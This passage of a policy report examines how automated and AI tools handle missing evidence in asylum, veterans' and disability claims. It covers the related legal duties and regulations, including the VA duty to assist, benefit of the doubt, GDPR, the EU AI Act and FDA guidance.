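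The Home Office responds that people still decide claims. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, calls it an aid to casework). This protects applicants only to the extent that caseworkers also read the transcript. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes came from time spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That is slightly too strong, because some users in the pilot said the summary refreshed their memory of a case, and someone who already knows the outline can read a long transcript faster without skipping any of it. The pilot didn't measure how much of the transcripts users skipped.

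Applicants are the people most likely to notice an omission, but the Home Office doesn't tell them that it has used AI on their case. They can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the AI summary. Showing them the summary would be an easy way to catch omissions, at least for those who can read it or have a lawyer.

Electronic Immigration Network reports that the borders inspector found the quality of asylum decisions had fallen to an "unacceptable level" in the second half of 2025, and linked this partly to pressure to clear cases quickly. The summaries had not yet reached all caseworkers, so not every problem with these decisions comes from the tool. But the same pressure gives caseworkers a reason to rely on the summaries now. The inspector has also described the effectiveness and reliability of one of the Home Office's AI tools as varied, and is considering an inspection,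 according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

GPT-4o, the model that produced the summaries, is now old. A newer one might make fewer mistakes, but switching to it would not change what counts as a failure or who can see the result.

### Evidence sheets for veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) faces the opposite problem from Robodebt, which had too little information about each person. A veteran's file can contain thousands of pages, and a fact that matters to the claim may be on only one of them. Since 2021, VA has used software that searches the file and lists the relevant evidence on a summary sheet for the staff member who decides the claim.

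The US Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) began its claims automation project with high blood pressure. Veterans whose military service caused the condition receive a monthly payment based on its severity. The software collected blood pressure readings and prescriptions from VA treatment records into summary sheets. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) checked 60 of the first 183 claims. Some sheets lacked readings or prescriptions. Others had wrong readings or did not show that a high reading came from an emergency visit, when stress can raise blood pressure.

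The inspectors blamed these faults mainly on the technology. The software missed relevant entries, picked up false ones and failed to recognise duplicates. It also didn't search all of VA's own health record systems, so a reading could be missing from the sheet even if someone had taken it. Each sheet had a note telling staff to check the other sources themselves.

Staff also reached inaccurate decisions in 16 of the 60 claims (27%). The inspectors traced these errors mainly to the project's instructions, so error-free sheets would not have prevented most of them. The instructions departed from VA's manual on which blood pressure counts as the usual one when readings vary, and on when the evidence is enough to decide a claim without a medical examination (that is, whether the record is determinable).

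The checks on the project failed too. VA's internal reviewers reported the sheets were 100% accurate, including ones in which the inspectors had found faults. A contractor later found faults in every sheet it examined. One of the project's leaders said the internal reviewers may have been the wrong people for the job because their expertise was not in automation. They may have been checking what was on each sheet, but much of the problem was what the software had left out.

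VA says it has since improved the system, and the inspectors accepted its progress in December 2025. By May 2026 the software covered more than 170 kinds of condition, according to The War Horse, a news site about military life. A former claims rater told the site that the sheets helped him decide more claims but were "really hit or miss", and he often had to find what they had missed.

In its own reviews, VA found accuracy of about 94% for single medical issues, below the 98% target, and about 84% for whole claims. The figures are compatible because a claim with three issues, each decided correctly 94% of the time, would be fully correct 83% of the time.

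It is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from the software. Accuracy was close to 97% in early 2022. VA then hired more than 10,000 new claims processors and later raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month, and either change could have lowered quality. In May 2026 accuracy was at its highest in two years, despite the wider use of automation. A lawyer who represents veterans objects that VA is assessing its own accuracy, and would rather count how many decisions fail on appeal.

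Later reports are more critical. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) links wrong decisions to the push for speed. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), employees blame an automated tool whose mistakes can delay or deny benefits. Staff who correct a tool's mistakes all day can describe them well, but are not well placed to measure how often the tool is right. To separate the effects of automation from those of the push for speed, VA could give the sheets to a random half of its staff, as Penda Health did with its alerts in Kenya, and have reviewers check both groups' decisions against the full files.

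A VA official told Congress in April that no AI in the department's systems denies claims, MeriTalk reported. A veteran can still lose money if a sheet leaves out the highest readings and a tired employee relies on it. The risk may be greatest for veterans with unusual histories. The chief scientist of GAO, the congressional audit office, warned in U.S. Medicine that AI follows statistical patterns and that veterans' experiences often differ dramatically from them.

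### A system that can grant but not refuse

VA also runs a system that decides, with no human involvement, some claims for monthly payments to the families of veterans who died because of their military service. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) explains how it works. The system scans documents such as the death certificate and the application, extracts the data and applies fixed rules. If the claim meets every rule, the system grants it, authorises the payment and writes the letter. Otherwise it passes the claim to staff, who gather more evidence and decide.

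Under VA's rules, a missing or unreadable fact therefore never leads straight to a refusal, and the worst it can cause is a longer wait. The bounds check in the heating-grant example did the reverse, making refusals fast and awards slow. DWP's letter scanner in Britain also limits the damage, because it can't affect entitlement.

The system granted about 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024, and the inspectors found that the evidence supported most of them. They estimated that at least 2% of the grants led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million in total. In some cases the system granted a claim without verifying that the claimant was eligible, or without medical evidence linking the death to a condition caused by military service. It decided these claims too early, although in the claimant's favour. Judging whether 2% is high would require the same figure for claims that staff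 decide.

Nearly all the decisions or letters, at least 8,000, had a legal or procedural defect. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, even when the system might have used other documents, such as proof of marriage. At least 7,000 notices omitted the findings in the family's favour, for example that the death was connected to service. Those findings bind VA in later decisions, so having them in writing would help a widow if VA later questioned her payments. Other defects were trivial, such as items listed in the wrong order on an internal form.

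A VA analyst had reported the missing evidence lists in April 2020, but the office responsible closed the report that month without changing anything because it thought the letters were good enough. VA also checked automated decisions against a shorter checklist than the one it used for staff decisions. The shorter checklist focused on whether the system had read the data correctly and followed its rules, which would not reveal that a rule itself was wrong.

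This is the best evidence here that automating a decision from scanned paper can help applicants, but automation most directly helps families with good files. VA often already has the veteran's medical and service history, so the family may only need to supply a death certificate and an application. If the certificate gives a vague cause of death, or the marriage is hard to prove, the claim goes to the ordinary queue. Those families gain only if the automatic grants leave staff more time for their claims.

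An office may have less to check a document against when the official register is on paper. Staff still check the owner's details in full on nearly every page of the handwritten Bengali land records described earlier. This saves much less work than granting claims automatically, but a misread name in a land register could leave someone without proof of ownership.

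## What do law and official guidance require when evidence is missing?

Official rules on missing evidence, which long predate AI, determine who must look for a missing document and who gets the benefit of the doubt if it isn't found. These rules vary by programme, so a system that refuses every claim without papers could be lawful in one and unlawful in another. Newer rules on AI and personal data require developers and offices to check their data and keep people in charge, but they rarely settle how to handle an individual incomplete file.

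### The duty to look

VA, the US veterans' department, has a *duty to assist* veterans in getting evidence for their claims. The duty is set out in *Department of Veterans Affairs assistance in developing claims*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. VA must first tell the claimant what evidence the claim needs and which parts VA will try to get. It must then request the records. If a private doctor, an employer or a state office holds them, VA sends one request and normally at least one follow-up. If a federal body holds them, VA must keep asking until it concludes that the records don't exist or that more requests would be futile. The claimant must help by naming the holder and the rough dates, and by authorising the release where necessary.

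An AI system that finds nothing in a veteran's file has not met this duty, because the record may still be with the army or a doctor in another state.

The regulation also gives a claimant a year to send what VA asked for. If the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days, VA may decide the claim on the evidence it has, but it must decide again if the claimant properly submits the missing evidence within the year.

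VA can stop helping when there is "no reasonable possibility" that more help would prove the claim, for example because the person never served. This test is close to asking whether the decision is determinable, but it is less strict because VA may also ignore remote possibilities.

VA must sometimes produce missing medical evidence itself. It must provide an examination or a medical opinion if the file doesn't have enough evidence to decide a disability claim but does show a current disability or symptoms, an event or illness in service, and some indication that the two *may* be linked. If a system refused such a claim because no doctor had confirmed the link, it would be refusing it for lack of evidence that VA was supposed to obtain.

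If the search fails, VA has to tell the claimant which records it could not get, what it tried and what it will do next. It must also explain that the claimant is ultimately responsible for providing the evidence. A system that kept a log of its requests could draft most of this notice.

### The doubt that remains

The claimant must still support the claim, but the statute, govinfo's *Claimant responsibility; benefit of the doubt*, requires VA to find for the claimant on any important issue where the evidence for and against is in "approximate balance". According to Congressional Research Service's *Veterans' Benefits* (2016), VA may deny a claim only if most of the weight of the evidence is against it.

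Suppose one doctor attributes a veteran's hearing loss to artillery fire, and another, equally convincing, attributes it to age. In an ordinary civil case, the person making the claim would lose, but under VA's rule the veteran wins. The rule applies only when the evidence for and against the claim is about equal. If VA has met its duty to help gather evidence and nothing in the file connects the hearing loss to military service, the rule doesn't apply.

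The statute gives no percentage for "approximate balance", so a programmer can't look up a threshold. Errors are also hard to undo in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Bufkin v. Collins* (March 2025) that VA's finding on whether the evidence is in approximate balance is mainly factual, and the veterans' court can overturn it only for clear error. So if a summary sheet leaves out one of two favourable letters, the veteran needs someone at VA to notice the omission.

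### The 1973 fire

In July 1973, a fire at the National Personnel Records Center near St. Louis destroyed about 16–18 million military personnel files. *The 1973 Fire, National Personnel Records Center*, published by the National Archives, estimates that the fire destroyed 80% of the files of Army personnel discharged between November 1912 and January 1960, and 75% of the files of Air Force personnel discharged between September 1947 and January 1964 whose surnames come alphabetically after Hubbard. There were no duplicates, microfilm copies or indexes.

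Unlike most gaps, this one has a fairly clear cause. Whether a file burned depended largely on the veteran's branch, discharge date and surname, and hardly at all on whether the veteran had been injured. VA usually still knows those three facts, so the files are roughly "missing at random" in Rubin's scheme. A model that learned to treat a missing service file as a sign of a weak claim would be wrong about these veterans. A few lines of code could instead use the three facts to recognise a probable fire loss and start the right procedure.

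Neil O'Hare's case shows that an official can make the same mistake by hand. He said he had hurt his right knee hiking in the snow at Fort Sheridan, Illinois, between November 1944 and February 1945. His service records had presumably burned. He submitted a letter from his doctor and statements from his two sisters, who recalled that he had no leg problems before the army and had seen doctors about his leg ever since. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals within VA, refused the claim. Someone had searched the base's morning reports for January and February 1945 and apparently found no mention of him or the injury.

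In *O'Hare v. Derwinski* (1991), the United States Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims set aside the refusal and sent the case back because the Board had not explained why it found the doctor and the sisters unconvincing, or why the evidence was not balanced. The court held that when service medical records are presumed destroyed, the Board has a heightened duty to explain its findings and to consider the benefit of the doubt carefully. The Board had come close to treating the lack of any mention of an injury as evidence that there was none. The search covered only two of the four months in question, which the judgment doesn't discuss.

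A burned record does not count in the veteran's favour either. William Cromer claimed that his dementia came from a fever of 108°F (42°C) in November 1945, while he was in the army. His records had probably burned too. VA found hospital extracts that showed brief stays that year for a sore throat and an abscess near the tonsils, but they did not directly support his claim. Cromer argued that, because the government had lost his records, the court should presume negligence and then presume that his service had caused the dementia. The Federal Circuit refused in *Cromer v. Nicholson* (2006). Congress had created presumptions for some veterans, such as those exposed to Agent Orange, but not for those whose records burned. The Board of Veterans' Appeals (2017) has similarly held that the heightened duty does not lower the standard of proof.

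The correct value for a burned record is "unknown". VA has to look for substitutes, and its *Reconstruct military records destroyed in NPRC fire* mentions unit records, morning reports and hospital admission records. An AI system could help a great deal with that search, since the documents are scattered and few people have time to read them.

The VA inspector general's audit, *VBA Generally Helped Veterans Obtain Damaged or Destroyed Records*, found that staff did not always follow the fire procedures on time or in the right order. Some veterans had to fill in the same forms several times. According to the American Legion Department of California's *VA Changes Claims Process for Veterans Affected by 1973 Records Fire*, VA began using a single packet of forms in July 2026 and now reuses the answers throughout the claim. National Security Journal reports that a 96-year-old says VA refused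 his claim by demanding documents that no longer exist. This is only his side of the dispute. His lawyer warns that the claim will end if he dies before the appeal.

A September 2026 White House order, *Accelerating Access to Veterans’ Benefits and Employment Opportunities*, requires the military to share personnel and health records with VA immediately on discharge. This is meant to prevent gaps in the records of people leaving the forces now.

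### Social Security and asylum

People who claim Social Security disability benefits have to prove their disability. The Social Security Administration's *20 CFR 404.1512* (2016) also requires them to disclose all the evidence they know of, whether or not it helps their claim. The agency helps by requesting medical records, and it can contact a doctor again, ask the claimant for more evidence, or pay for an examination.

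The Social Security Administration's *How we consider evidence* distinguishes *insufficient* evidence, which lacks information the agency needs for a decision, from *inconsistent* evidence, which conflicts. Software often treats these as one problem, but more records may fix insufficient evidence and make inconsistencies worse. If the evidence is still insufficient after the agency has tried to add to it, the agency decides on what it has. The Congressional Research Service points out that claimants don't get the benefit of the doubt, so a claimant whose evidence is evenly balanced loses.

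Asylum seekers may have fled without any papers. The UN refugee agency's *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* puts the burden of proof on the applicant in principle, but gives the applicant and the examiner a shared duty to establish the facts. In some cases the examiner may have to find the evidence. That can be difficult because the government the applicant fled may hold the missing document, and asking for it could endanger the applicant's relatives.

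Under the handbook, an examiner who has obtained and checked the available evidence should give the applicant the benefit of the doubt if satisfied that the applicant is generally credible. The applicant's account must be coherent and plausible and must not contradict generally known facts. The handbook does not bind courts, but many use it as a guide. The applicant's own words are especially important under the handbook's approach, so an AI summary that omits one of two detentions could do serious harm by making a consistent account look contradictory.

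| Setting | Who has to look for missing evidence | Who gains from remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' compensation | VA, with the claimant's help | The claimant, if the evidence is roughly balanced |
| Social Security disability | The claimant, with some help from the agency | The agency |
| Asylum, under the UN handbook | The applicant and the examiner | The applicant, if generally credible |

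### A calibrated system can apply the wrong rule

Suppose that VA staff have approved 60% of past claims with service records and 20% of those without. A model trained on these decisions gives a new claim without records a 20% chance of approval. That estimate may be perfectly calibrated, because staff would approve about one such claim in five, but it doesn't show whether they should approve the claim.

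The legal question is whether the evidence in this file is at least roughly balanced. If the file contains a doctor's letter and two witness statements in the veteran's favour and nothing against the claim, VA can refuse only if it finds them unconvincing and explains why. The 20% doesn't measure the strength of the evidence in this file, and it may also reflect many past refusals that were wrong.

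Even if a model could estimate the true chance that military service caused an injury, the office would still need a threshold for deciding the claim. At exactly 50%, a veteran should win but a Social Security claimant should lose. In asylum cases, the threshold for future danger can be far lower. The US Supreme Court reasoned in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that someone with a 10% chance of being shot or tortured could have a well-founded fear of persecution. A program that refused every asylum applicant below 50% would apply the wrong rule to that person, however accurate its estimate.

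A vendor therefore can't sell the same default to all three offices. The software needs a setting for who gets the benefit of any remaining doubt, and a lawyer who knows the programme should choose it. Robodebt wrongly put the burden on people to disprove an estimate.

### Rights over personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to files whether or not an office uses AI. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own.

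If software misreads £1,100 as £7,100, the claimant has a clear right to a correction. The right to have missing information added is more limited because it depends on the purpose of the processing. If a benefits office needs the partner's income, a file without it is incomplete, but the office has no duty to collect the couple's medical history just because the file lacks it.

Imputed values are harder to classify. If an office records an estimated income as though the claimant had reported it, the record is wrong even if the estimate is close. The office has a better case that the record is accurate if it clearly labels the income as an estimate, so offices have a legal reason to keep estimates separate from recorded facts.

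These rights depend on people finding out what their file contains. A patient will not ask to correct a transcript she doesn't know exists. The GDPR also has no rule on whether an office should approve or refuse a claim while a fact is missing. However, Article 18 lets people restrict the use of data while an organisation checks a disputed fact, which can temporarily keep a doubtful figure out of a decision.

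### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes some uses as high-risk, including systems that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits, triage emergency patients or examine asylum claims. Three of its duties, in the wording of 2024, bear on gaps:

- Developers must look for gaps and shortcomings in their training and test data that would prevent them from complying, and work out how to address them. The data must be, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose (Article 10).
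- An organisation that uses the system and controls its input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 26).
- The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it (Article 14).

The first duty covers thousands of files at once. The second is hard to apply to a single file because one woman's record cannot be "representative", though a chest-pain record without a troponin result might lack *relevant* data. None of the three duties clearly requires a system to flag a missing fact or abstain. The duty of oversight comes closest, because a doctor can't judge an answer properly without knowing that the record behind it is incomplete.

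The duties also don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is in 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. That could help a hospital compare a model's errors between ethnic groups, but only for patients whose records include their ethnicity.

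### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement. Finally, the professional must be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation.

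The last condition is the most relevant to missing evidence. In the 2022 edition of its guidance, FDA said the software should show the professional missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the condition in the 2026 edition requires a description of inputs and data quality, a plain-language account of limitations, and output with context about the individual patient. A developer who wants to avoid device regulation therefore has a good reason to show what is missing. But the guidance is not binding, and this is a condition for an exemption, so it doesn't oblige every medical AI system to disclose a missing test.

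FDA expects the general medical sources behind a recommendation, such as clinical guidelines, to be accurate and "not omitting material information", but its definition of patient information has no such requirement. A program could therefore apply an excellent guideline to a record that lacks a troponin result and still satisfy the condition about medical information.

A system that estimates whether the woman with chest pain is having a heart attack would probably count as a device anyway. FDA gives the example of software that predicts future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. It does not intend to regulate this software as a device, but the same software remains under its oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises FDA for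 not explaining when a decision becomes "time critical". It adds that the guidance leaves out tools for patients and does not specifically address AI.

Whether the software is a device also depends on how it receives her electrocardiogram. Software that analyses the trace is a device, but software that uses a doctor's written description of it may not be. The status of software that reads scanned paper is less clear. FDA counts an image as medical if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if the image was made for another purpose. Read literally, this could include a photograph of a referral letter, but FDA's examples are images of the body or samples from it.

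### AI in American government

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets separate rules for American agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that forms a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects and the quality of their data, monitor them, train the staff who use them, and give people affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply.

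These practices could expose a system that fails on incomplete files, if the test files have realistic gaps. The memorandum itself doesn't set a rule for gaps, and it leaves benefit-of-the-doubt laws in place. It may also be hard to tell whether a tool is covered, because a careful employee might treat a summary sheet as one source among many, while a rushed one might use it as the principal basis of the decision.

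### What developers tell their models

The *Model Spec*, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. By that order, a model should withhold an answer that is probably wrong. But the ranking does not quantify how much worse one outcome is than another, so a hospital cannot use it to decide how confident a model must be before answering.

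OpenAI also wants models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking the user. In many ordinary conversations, such as planning a trip, a model can give a useful answer, state its assumptions and invite a correction. But in a benefit claim, a stated assumption about the partner's income is safe only if somebody checks it before the office acts.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly asks for calibrated uncertainty and for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but warns against unnecessary questions during simple tasks. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can take a lot of time, it encourages Claude to find ways to ask without stopping all work, or to make choices that people can see and reverse. Asking for a payslip while processing the rest of the file would fit this advice, but stopping someone's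 benefit in the meantime would not, because a family may be unable to reverse the effects of a missed rent payment.

Both documents set general standards, so an office still has to tell the model what a blank means on its own forms and who gets the benefit of the doubt. The guidelines also describe how the companies intend their models to behave, but in the experiments described earlier, models often answered when they should not have.

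### Marking machine-transcribed text

None of these rules clearly requires an office to mark text that software has transcribed from paper. The closest is Article 50 of the AI Act, whose transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 50 requires developers of systems that generate synthetic text to mark the output as AI-generated in a form that other software can detect. Systems on the market before that date have longer to comply with this duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

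It is debatable whether a transcript counts as synthetic text. The article exempts systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. A faithful transcript would seem to qualify for this exemption, but one that turns "penicillin" into "penicillamine" has changed the meaning. The developer can't know in advance on which pages the system will make such an error.

Even if the duty applied, every transcript would carry the same mark, so a doctor would learn that software had produced the text but not which word had been hard for it to read.
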